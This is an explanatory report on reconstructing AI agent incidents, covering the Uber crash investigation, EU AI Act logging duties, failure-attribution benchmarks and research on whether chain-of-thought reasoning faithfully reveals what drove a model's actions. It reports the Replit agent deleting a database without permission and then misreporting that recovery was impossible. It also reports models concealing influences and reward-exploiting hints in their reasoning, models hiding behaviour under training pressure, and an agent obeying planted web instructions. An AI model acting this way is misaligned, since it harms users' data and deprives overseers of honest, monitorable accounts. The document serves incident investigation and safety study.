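On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the findings, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

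Uber's software worked in stages. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects. The software then labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the typical goal of such an object and from its earlier positions, and planned the car's movements around that path. The car recorded the result of each stage:

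| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Further events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | First detection by lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | |
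| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency, and the car travelled roughly 87 metres in that time. Investigators used this timeline to trace the delay to design choices. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the record of the woman's steady movement across the road, and it treated her as stationary when it labelled her "other". It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and never labelled her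 a pedestrian.

Other choices affected the final second. When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second and did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. By the end of the second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit of about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, although police estimated that it could reach about 0.9 on that road. In that situation, the software was designed to slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

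The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a log limited to errors would have been empty.

The NTSB had data from Volvo's control modules as well as from Uber. The modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the two records of the car's movements agreed. But Volvo's modules held nothing about how Uber's software had classified the woman, so for that part of the timeline the NTSB depended on data from the company under investigation. A communication delay also left a small gap in the record, so the data don't show whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

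Investigators could reconstruct the failure because the software was divided into modules that passed readable values to one another, such as the label "bicycle" and the prediction "not moving". Uber's engineers had written the rules that connected these values, so investigators could see that when the label changed, the system dropped the object's earlier positions and predicted that it would stay still. They could not explain a module's results when its internal work was not visible. For example, the timeline records each switch between "vehicle" and "other" but not what in the sensor data caused it.

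The maintenance agent in the invented case has far less of this structure. Its scaffolding and tools can be logged separately, but a single network turns the context into the command through billions of arithmetic operations, and no intermediate value is labelled "live database" or anything similar.

Volvo and Uber each simulated what would have happened with different software. Volvo modelled 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensor performance, and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber itself ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer held back braking. Uber reported that this version would have identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun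 braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much any single design choice contributed.

In its main finding, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The evidence came from a camera inside the car rather than from the software record, even though this record was unusually good. The video showed her looking down from 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture. These findings explain why nothing stopped the harm, which no log of the software could have shown.

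### What the EU's AI Act requires

The NTSB could investigate because Uber had kept detailed data for its own development work. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant changes to the system, monitoring it after deployment, and helping deployers oversee its use.

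The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A provider of any other system could plausibly comply without storing the assembled context or the sampling settings.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. That is much longer than Anthropic's 30-day default in 2025.

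Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after they learn of the incident. The deadline is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may therefore have to report before the reconstruction is finished, so they can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

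The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the Act covered the invented case, the agent's provider could not add a confirmation rule to the system prompt, check whether the deletions stopped, and report afterwards. Once it had informed the authorities, it could make the change without their permission. Keeping an untouched copy of the whole system and experimenting on another would serve both the provider and the authorities better.

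The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including the duties in Articles 12 and 19. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those rules were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products under EU safety law.

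It is less clear when Article 73 applies. It belongs to a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the general date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without their own date. But the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, also postpones the section that defines which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty formally applies already, but the definition of the systems it covers is not yet in effect, so providers of high-risk systems probably don't have to report under it before December 2027.

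The maintenance agent probably would not fall under these articles, since maintaining a company's databases is not normally a high-risk use. The provider of its model might still have a separate reporting duty. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as having systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and include a root cause analysis. They point out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

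### Technical standards for logging

The AI Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Two are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. Companies that follow a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for public comment. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), iTeh Standards' sample of the 2025 draft, lists a planned publication date of June 2027 for the European edition of the international standard.

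The 2025 draft specifies events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, signs that a model's performance is drifting, and human interventions. VDE's summary of the information to log focuses on failures, covering error codes, severity, retries, fallback mechanisms and recovery steps, along with times and the identity of components and users. The draft does not prescribe a format, but an annex provides a sample data structure.

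This suits faults that a system can detect. The invented case had no such fault, because the search returned a document and the database server carried out a valid command. The employee's request and its outcome would each trigger an entry, but no trigger on the list is specific to documents that an agent retrieves. The note might therefore appear in the log only if the company had decided beforehand to record it. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

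## Execution traces: finding the step where a run went wrong

Even a complete log only lists separate events, so investigators link them into an execution trace to see how one led to another. A parent link connects a step to the step that started it. For example, if an agent hands a document search to a second agent, the second agent's steps are children of the step that delegated the search. A data link connects a step that produced information to a later step that used it. The steps and their data links form a dependency graph.

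The run in the invented case might look like this, with the employee's request as the parent of every step:

| Step | What the agent did | Used results from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned the clean-up | The request |
| 2 | Listed the databases it could reach | 1 |
| 3 | Searched the company's documents for their status | 2 |
| 4 | Read the note and took the customer database to be retired | 3 |
| 5 | Deleted temporary files on the test server | 1 |
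| 6 | Looked up the name and size of each database | 2 |
| 7 | Chose which databases to delete | 2, 4, 6 |
| 8 | Checked that its credential allowed deletion | 7 |
| 9 | Sent the delete command | 7, 8 |

Working backwards from step 9, the engineers can set step 5 aside, because nothing that led to the deletion used its result.

The scaffolding can record parent links automatically, but data links usually have to be judged. Everything a single agent reads tends to stay in its context, so at step 9 the model had received the results of all eight earlier steps. The log shows what information was available, but not which of it mattered. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a language model draw the data links, and don't accept the order of two steps as enough evidence that the later one used the earlier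 one's result.

### The decisive step and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Let τ be the actual run, and τ(t) the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive step is then

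t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

In the invented case, this is step 4. If the agent had treated the note as unconfirmed and checked for recent activity, the database would have survived. Correcting step 7 or step 9 would also have saved it, but the definition requires the earliest such step. Step 3 doesn't count because searching the documents wasn't a mistake.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If there is no backup, that is step 9, because until the agent sent the command it could still have checked the database and stopped. Engineers can use step 4 to see where better judgement by the agent would first have helped, and step 9 to see the last moment at which a confirmation prompt or a narrower credential could have blocked the deletion.

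Chen and colleagues also take each component's role into account. If a component meant to catch errors misses one, they attribute the failure to the step where that happened. Suppose a second model had to approve deletions at step 8 and approved this one. They would attribute the failure to step 8, even though the agent could still have stopped after receiving approval.

### The first benchmark for finding the step

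Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could find the decisive step, a task they call automated failure attribution. They built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and reasoning. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the systems, and each of these supplied one run of at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

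Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure. When one of them was unsure of a label, all three discussed it until they agreed. They then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

The researchers then tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the all-at-once method, they gave the model the whole log and prompted it to identify the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, they added one step of the log at a time until the model flagged a mistake. In binary search, they prompted the model to choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step was left.

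All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% correct, and step-by-step was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. All-at-once named the correct step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. All four figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the original question. All-at-once was more useful for narrowing the search, since on the long runs its answer fell within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time.

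### What fuller traces add

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the complete input to every step, along with each system's code, prompts and tools.

GPT-4o had software for skimming all the outputs and opening individual steps. With full traces, it found the labelled step in 30% of runs. With outputs alone, it found the step in 17%, so the paper's reported 76% improvement is relative. Leaving out only the inputs reduced accuracy to 19%, and leaving out only the description of the system reduced it to 23%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, which a later section covers, raised accuracy to 33%.

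These results support the advice in the section on logs to store the context exactly as assembled.

### What dependency graphs add

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dependency graph to separate minor errors from the one that decided the outcome. A language model first lists everything in the run that looks wrong. It then links one step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model judges both conditions by reading the trace, without rerunning the system. Applied strictly, the second condition would remove real links. In the invented case, step 7 needed both the list of databases and the note, so neither was enough by itself.

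The model proposes a decisive step from this graph, and a second stage checks it. A model writes a corrected version of the whole run and predicts the outcome if only the first *i* steps had been corrected. The score S(i) measures how similar that outcome is to the correct answer, and the gain from correcting step *i* is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The method starts from the proposed step and follows links in both directions for as long as it finds a positive gain. It then selects from the steps it has collected.

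In one example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. The correct answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The coordinating agent passed them on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 a third agent invented a solution from them. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12, because correcting step 8 or 9 would have reduced the error without removing it.

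Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works backwards from the final answer, or from the last step if the run ended without one. It marks where an error entered, which steps passed it on and which corrected it. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. EMFA then uses a language model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. When a model picked the candidate steps directly instead, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% on short runs and from 33% to 19% on long ones.

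### Which scores can be compared

The results below all use the 184 Who&When runs and the same human labels. They show how often each method named the exact step.

| Method | Model | Given the correct answer? | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step-by-step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
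| Step-by-step, as tested for DCFA | Average of six newer models | Yes | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA | Average of six newer models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| EMFA, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The rows in which the model had the correct answer suggest how much of the progress comes from better models. On short runs, newer models alone added about two points and DCFA added 17. On long runs, each added about seven. EMFA scored higher with less information, but a different team tested it with a different model.

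Newer models may be catching up with these methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted current models with the logs. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long ones, at 39.3%. Those percentages correspond to 33 of 63 short runs and 11 of 28 long ones, so the test probably covered only about half the benchmark. One more correct answer on a long run would add 3.6 points.

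TraceElephant's 30% doesn't belong in the table because it was measured on different runs, with a different definition of the step. Even scores on TraceElephant may not be comparable with each other, since *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses its runs but discards the recorded inputs.

A method can also score well by using a shortcut. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run. On their data it was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up and the labels put the failure at the end. They propose reporting only a method's improvement over the best rule of this kind.

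Inserting errors on purpose avoids the need for human labels but creates another shortcut. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the inserted text can reveal the faulty step without any tracing between steps. In runs from two of the agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation picked the faulty one in 95% to 100% of cases.

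Exact-step scores can also make a method look less useful than it is. *VERSE* (2026) deleted a crucial edit from 90 successful runs and had a model diagnose the failures by reading the traces. The model identified the kind of fault in 97% of cases and the exact step in only 4%, but it was within one step in 88%. That is close enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. (AI analysts also made mistakes in a real investigation, which the section on the Hugging Face incident covers.)

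### Hard cases for the decisive step

Suppose the agent in the invented case made two mistakes, each enough to cause the deletion. It trusted the note at step 4, and at step 6 it misread the customer database's name and mistook the database for a test copy. Correcting either mistake alone would not have prevented the deletion, so the run seems to have no decisive step. The but-for test fails here for the same reason.

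Zhang and colleagues' definition might avoid this, since it assumes that after a step is corrected, later actions are also adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing the second mistake, step 4 is decisive. But then almost any early mistake would be decisive if the agent still had time to recover from it. DCFA instead picks the correction that reduces the failure most. This can work when an answer is partly right, but a database is either deleted or not, and neither correction reduces that harm.

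It makes more sense to let an analysis identify several faulty steps or components than to limit it to one. *POIROT* (2026) marks each of seven components of a medical system as implicated or not, so it can implicate more than one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure.

Mistakes whose effects appear much later are also hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues found the mistaken step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third. They suggest that a bad early decision, such as dividing up a task wrongly, may stay hidden until a later search fails. Some mistakes happen before the trace begins. Someone may have written the incorrect note months before step 1, and no analysis of the agent's run alone could find that.

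Human experts often disagree about the step as well. In Who&When, the labellers were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their labellers discussed the cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement on a similar scale of 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps.

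In the benchmarks, experts settle these disagreements by discussion and agree on a single label for scoring, so a method can lose points for an answer that one of the experts first gave. An investigator doesn't have to force a consensus. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving a case unresolved if the trace doesn't isolate the origin of the failure, and naming the missing observation.

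### Why the model took the step

Even if the engineers agree that the run went wrong at step 4, they still don't know why the model relied on the note. The note's wording, the model's training or an unlucky random draw could each explain it, and the trace would look the same in all three cases.

Naming a step also favours causes that enter the run at a particular step. In the invented case, only the note does, out of four candidate causes. The missing confirmation rule, the model's training and the broad credential were there throughout, so a method whose output must be a step number cannot identify them. A finding that "the agent failed at step 4" is therefore no evidence that the credential was harmless.

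### From failed tasks to harmful actions

Most of the runs behind these scores ended with a wrong answer or an unfinished task. But the agent in the invented case may have finished its task, since every command worked and the test server may well have been clean afterwards.

That could leave some methods without a failure to trace back from. EMFA derives its success criteria from the user's request alone and looks for a mismatch at the end of the run. The employee asked for a clean test server and got one, so EMFA might find no mismatch. The engineers would have to add the condition that the customer database must still exist, which the request never mentioned.

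DCFA would have a different problem, because it predicts the effect of correcting the first few steps while leaving the later ones unchanged. If the engineers corrected only step 4, the delete command would still be there at step 9, so a literal prediction would show no gain until they corrected step 9 too.

Naagarajan and Streif come closest to testing harmful actions. Their agents handled airline and retail requests, and a program checked the resulting database. They replayed each failed run to find the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. In the other 530, the agent stopped when it could still have reached the goal. For those 66, always choosing the last step was about as accurate as chance. An investigator therefore can't assume that the harmful step is the last one, or that a method that is good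 at finding where agents stop too early will also find where they do damage.

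## The model's written reasoning as evidence

The engineers will probably read what the model wrote to find out why it relied on the note at step 4. That text comes in several forms, which people often conflate when they discuss incidents.

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many providers show customers only a summary of it. An after-the-fact explanation is what the model writes when someone later asks why it acted.

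The chain of thought is the best evidence, because only this text could have influenced the action. By the time the model writes a delete command, its reasoning is part of the context, and every word of it can change the probabilities of the words that follow. A summary is weaker evidence because it leaves things out, possibly including the sentence that mattered. An explanation written afterward is the weakest, because the model writes it from a different context. That context now includes the damage and an upset user, and the scaffolding may have removed the original reasoning from it.

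The message a model writes to the user along with its action is also a poor substitute for its written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. These counts are approximate because they rely on keywords, but keyword errors could hardly explain such a large gap.

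Investigators who have only the text meant for users should therefore ask the provider for the raw reasoning. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack it, because companies report voluntarily and the reasoning may be sensitive.

### What the Replit agent wrote afterwards

After an AI agent deleted SaaStr's database in July 2025, the company's founder, Jason Lemkin, pressed the agent to explain. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment."

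In posts of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method but agree that he got the data back. Lemkin concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

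The false claim that Lemkin could not roll back the changes spread anyway. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* stated it as fact, and also reported that Replit's chief executive had said the company had backups.

An investigator should check each claim in such an account separately. The agent admitted running database commands without permission, and the log can confirm that. Its claim about recovery could also be tested, and it was wrong. But no log entry could confirm or refute that it "panicked". The model could have written that without any memory of its earlier computation, because the conversation was about a destroyed database and people often explain such mistakes by saying they panicked.

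The wording of the question can shape the answer too. Suppose the employee in the invented case asks, "Why did you delete it without asking me?" and the agent replies that it should have asked for confirmation. The reply is weak evidence that the missing confirmation rule was a cause, because the employee's question already contained the idea.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

The chain of thought avoids these problems, but its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually determined the output, is hard to measure. A researcher has to know what determined the output, and in a real incident nobody does. Researchers get around this by planting an influence themselves.

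Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Young's own version of the experiment works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, say D, and ask again with a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
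3. Keep the run only if the answer changes to D.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of kept runs that include an acknowledgement. An answer can also change to the hinted answer, D, by chance, which would make an honest model look unfaithful. *CRoS* (2026) reduces that risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by making them open-ended so a random guess rarely matches the hint.

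Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an investigator shouldn't assume that a long, careful-looking chain of thought is complete.

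Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered more, as did the method of judging:

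| Hint | Runs in which it changed the answer | Disclosure rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords first, then three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
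| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert. The keyword rule counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. So in roughly four in ten of those runs, the model seems to have mentioned the expert without giving the opinion as its reason. Likewise, the agent's reasoning may mention the outdated note without giving it as the reason for deleting the database.

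Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. An investigator therefore can't look up a model's disclosure rate and apply it to an incident. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, the engineers' model probably wouldn't have mentioned the note, because the note would have looked helpful.

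These measurements are hard to extend to the newest commercial models. When outsiders receive only a summary of the reasoning and it doesn't mention a hint, they cannot tell whether the full reasoning did.

Researchers also disagree about what the omissions mean. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticises treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model, a practice it finds in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that omitting a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. This is a fair objection to calling the model deceptive, since any short text about a large computation leaves things out, but an investigator still can't conclude from a missing reference that the note had no influence.

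### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A stronger defence of the chain of thought is that hint experiments are too easy. A model can follow the suggestion "the answer is D" without mentioning it, but it may need to write out its reasoning to complete harder tasks.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer has a stack of layers, and while it computes a token, information moves only up through them. To feed a late result into an early layer, the model has to write it out as a token and then read that token. A calculation with enough steps in sequence must therefore pass through the text. Since models first learn from human writing, they tend to use that text in ways people can understand.

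Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to. On easier tasks a model may still write down its reasoning, which can expose misbehaviour, but it does not have to. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and colleagues had earlier found that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

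In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested on a large scale whether a chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model. METR accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue.

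The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and the reader had to solve it and add 4. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary for a clue if the model could work out the answer without it at most 1% of the time. Three of the hints from Anthropic's study were trivial by this measure, since every model could use them without written reasoning.

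Among 21,272 runs in which the reasoning was necessary, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, then read each problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether there had been one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did almost as well on trivial clues, even when the reasoning didn't acknowledge them.

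These results depend on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, a model works through the arithmetic in a clue but writes that the numbers came from a dream. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are visible. That may be enough for a monitor that has to raise an alarm, but an investigator would still not know which document misled an agent. Under a stricter definition that required mentioning the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues consistently. The researchers acknowledge that this prompt may have led to more mentions of the clues, though the results held up against modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

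The argument gives the engineers in the invented case little reassurance, because a model does not need a long chain of reasoning to get from "this database is retired" to "delete it". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

Even when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. The model may have to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age affects the diagnosis without any written step.

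They tested the idea on real diagnostic data for thyroid disease, using cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. For each case, they sampled many chains of thought with a fact about the patient in the prompt and many without it. From the rates of correct answers with and without the fact, they calculated R, the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. R has the same formula as the lower bound on the probability of necessity.

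Bürger and colleagues compare R with the share of correct answers in which the model's reasoning actively uses the fact. If that share is lower than R, the reasoning leaves out some of the fact's influence.

In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a data field that recorded a query about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never listed either as a factor.

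The researchers then checked whether these facts had bypassed the reasoning. They took reasoning the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and kept the reasoning unchanged. The answer shifted by only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never named these facts as an influence.

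This is consistent with METR's result, because METR's models had to decipher the clue in writing, whereas a patient's sex can influence many small steps without being the subject of any. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be reliable evidence of an influence when that influence needs a long enough run of computation devoted mainly to it. They tested only models with up to 31 billion weights, on harmless tasks, so it isn't clear how often larger agents omit influences this way.

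In the invented case, R is the 50% calculated earlier from the deletion rates with and without the note. Suppose the agent gives the note as a reason in only 10% of the runs with the note that end in deletion. Then in at least 40% of those runs, the note influenced the agent, but the agent didn't give it as a reason. The calculation can't show whether the actual run was one of them, which is why Bürger and colleagues make no claims about individual responses.

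### How training can spoil the evidence

Training can make reasoning less useful as evidence, especially if developers reward or penalise the reasoning itself. If the provider in the invented case had penalised any chain of thought containing a plan to skip confirmation, the model could have avoided the penalty by asking for confirmation, or by skipping it without writing down the plan. A reward based only on the reasoning text would be the same in both cases. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure of this kind led models to hide undesirable behaviour.

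Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look good. Reasoning that human raters see can affect the scores they give. Rewards for brevity can make a model leave out important steps.

A model may not disclose what it did, even if training never rewarded or penalized its written reasoning. Young reports that in Anthropic's experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

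The quality of this evidence can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators should therefore ask the provider whether any part of training scored the reasoning of the exact version involved in the incident.

### What an investigator can infer

Suppose the maintenance agent's chain of thought reads, "The note lists this database as retired, so it is safe to delete." The model wrote this before it issued the command, and the log confirms that it had retrieved the note. The note is therefore the leading explanation, but the model may have been about to delete the database anyway and used the note as a justification. To test this, the engineers can run the agent again without the note or resample the reasoning from an earlier point, as the next section explains.

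Investigators need to take particular care with reasoning that makes the model appear to have acted responsibly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that were required to stay faithful to a source text, and they often overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without ever mentioning the override.

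A damaging statement usually deserves more weight. Korbak and colleagues quote an agent that had fallen for planted instructions: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Training rarely rewards a model for writing such things, so it is hard to dismiss them as an attempt to look good. (The section on the Hugging Face incident has further examples.)

Now suppose that the reasoning never mentions the note. Other evidence makes it 50% likely that the note influenced the deletion, and the model never gives a note as its reason if the note had no influence. If the model discloses 25% of real influences, the engineers should lower their estimate to

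(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

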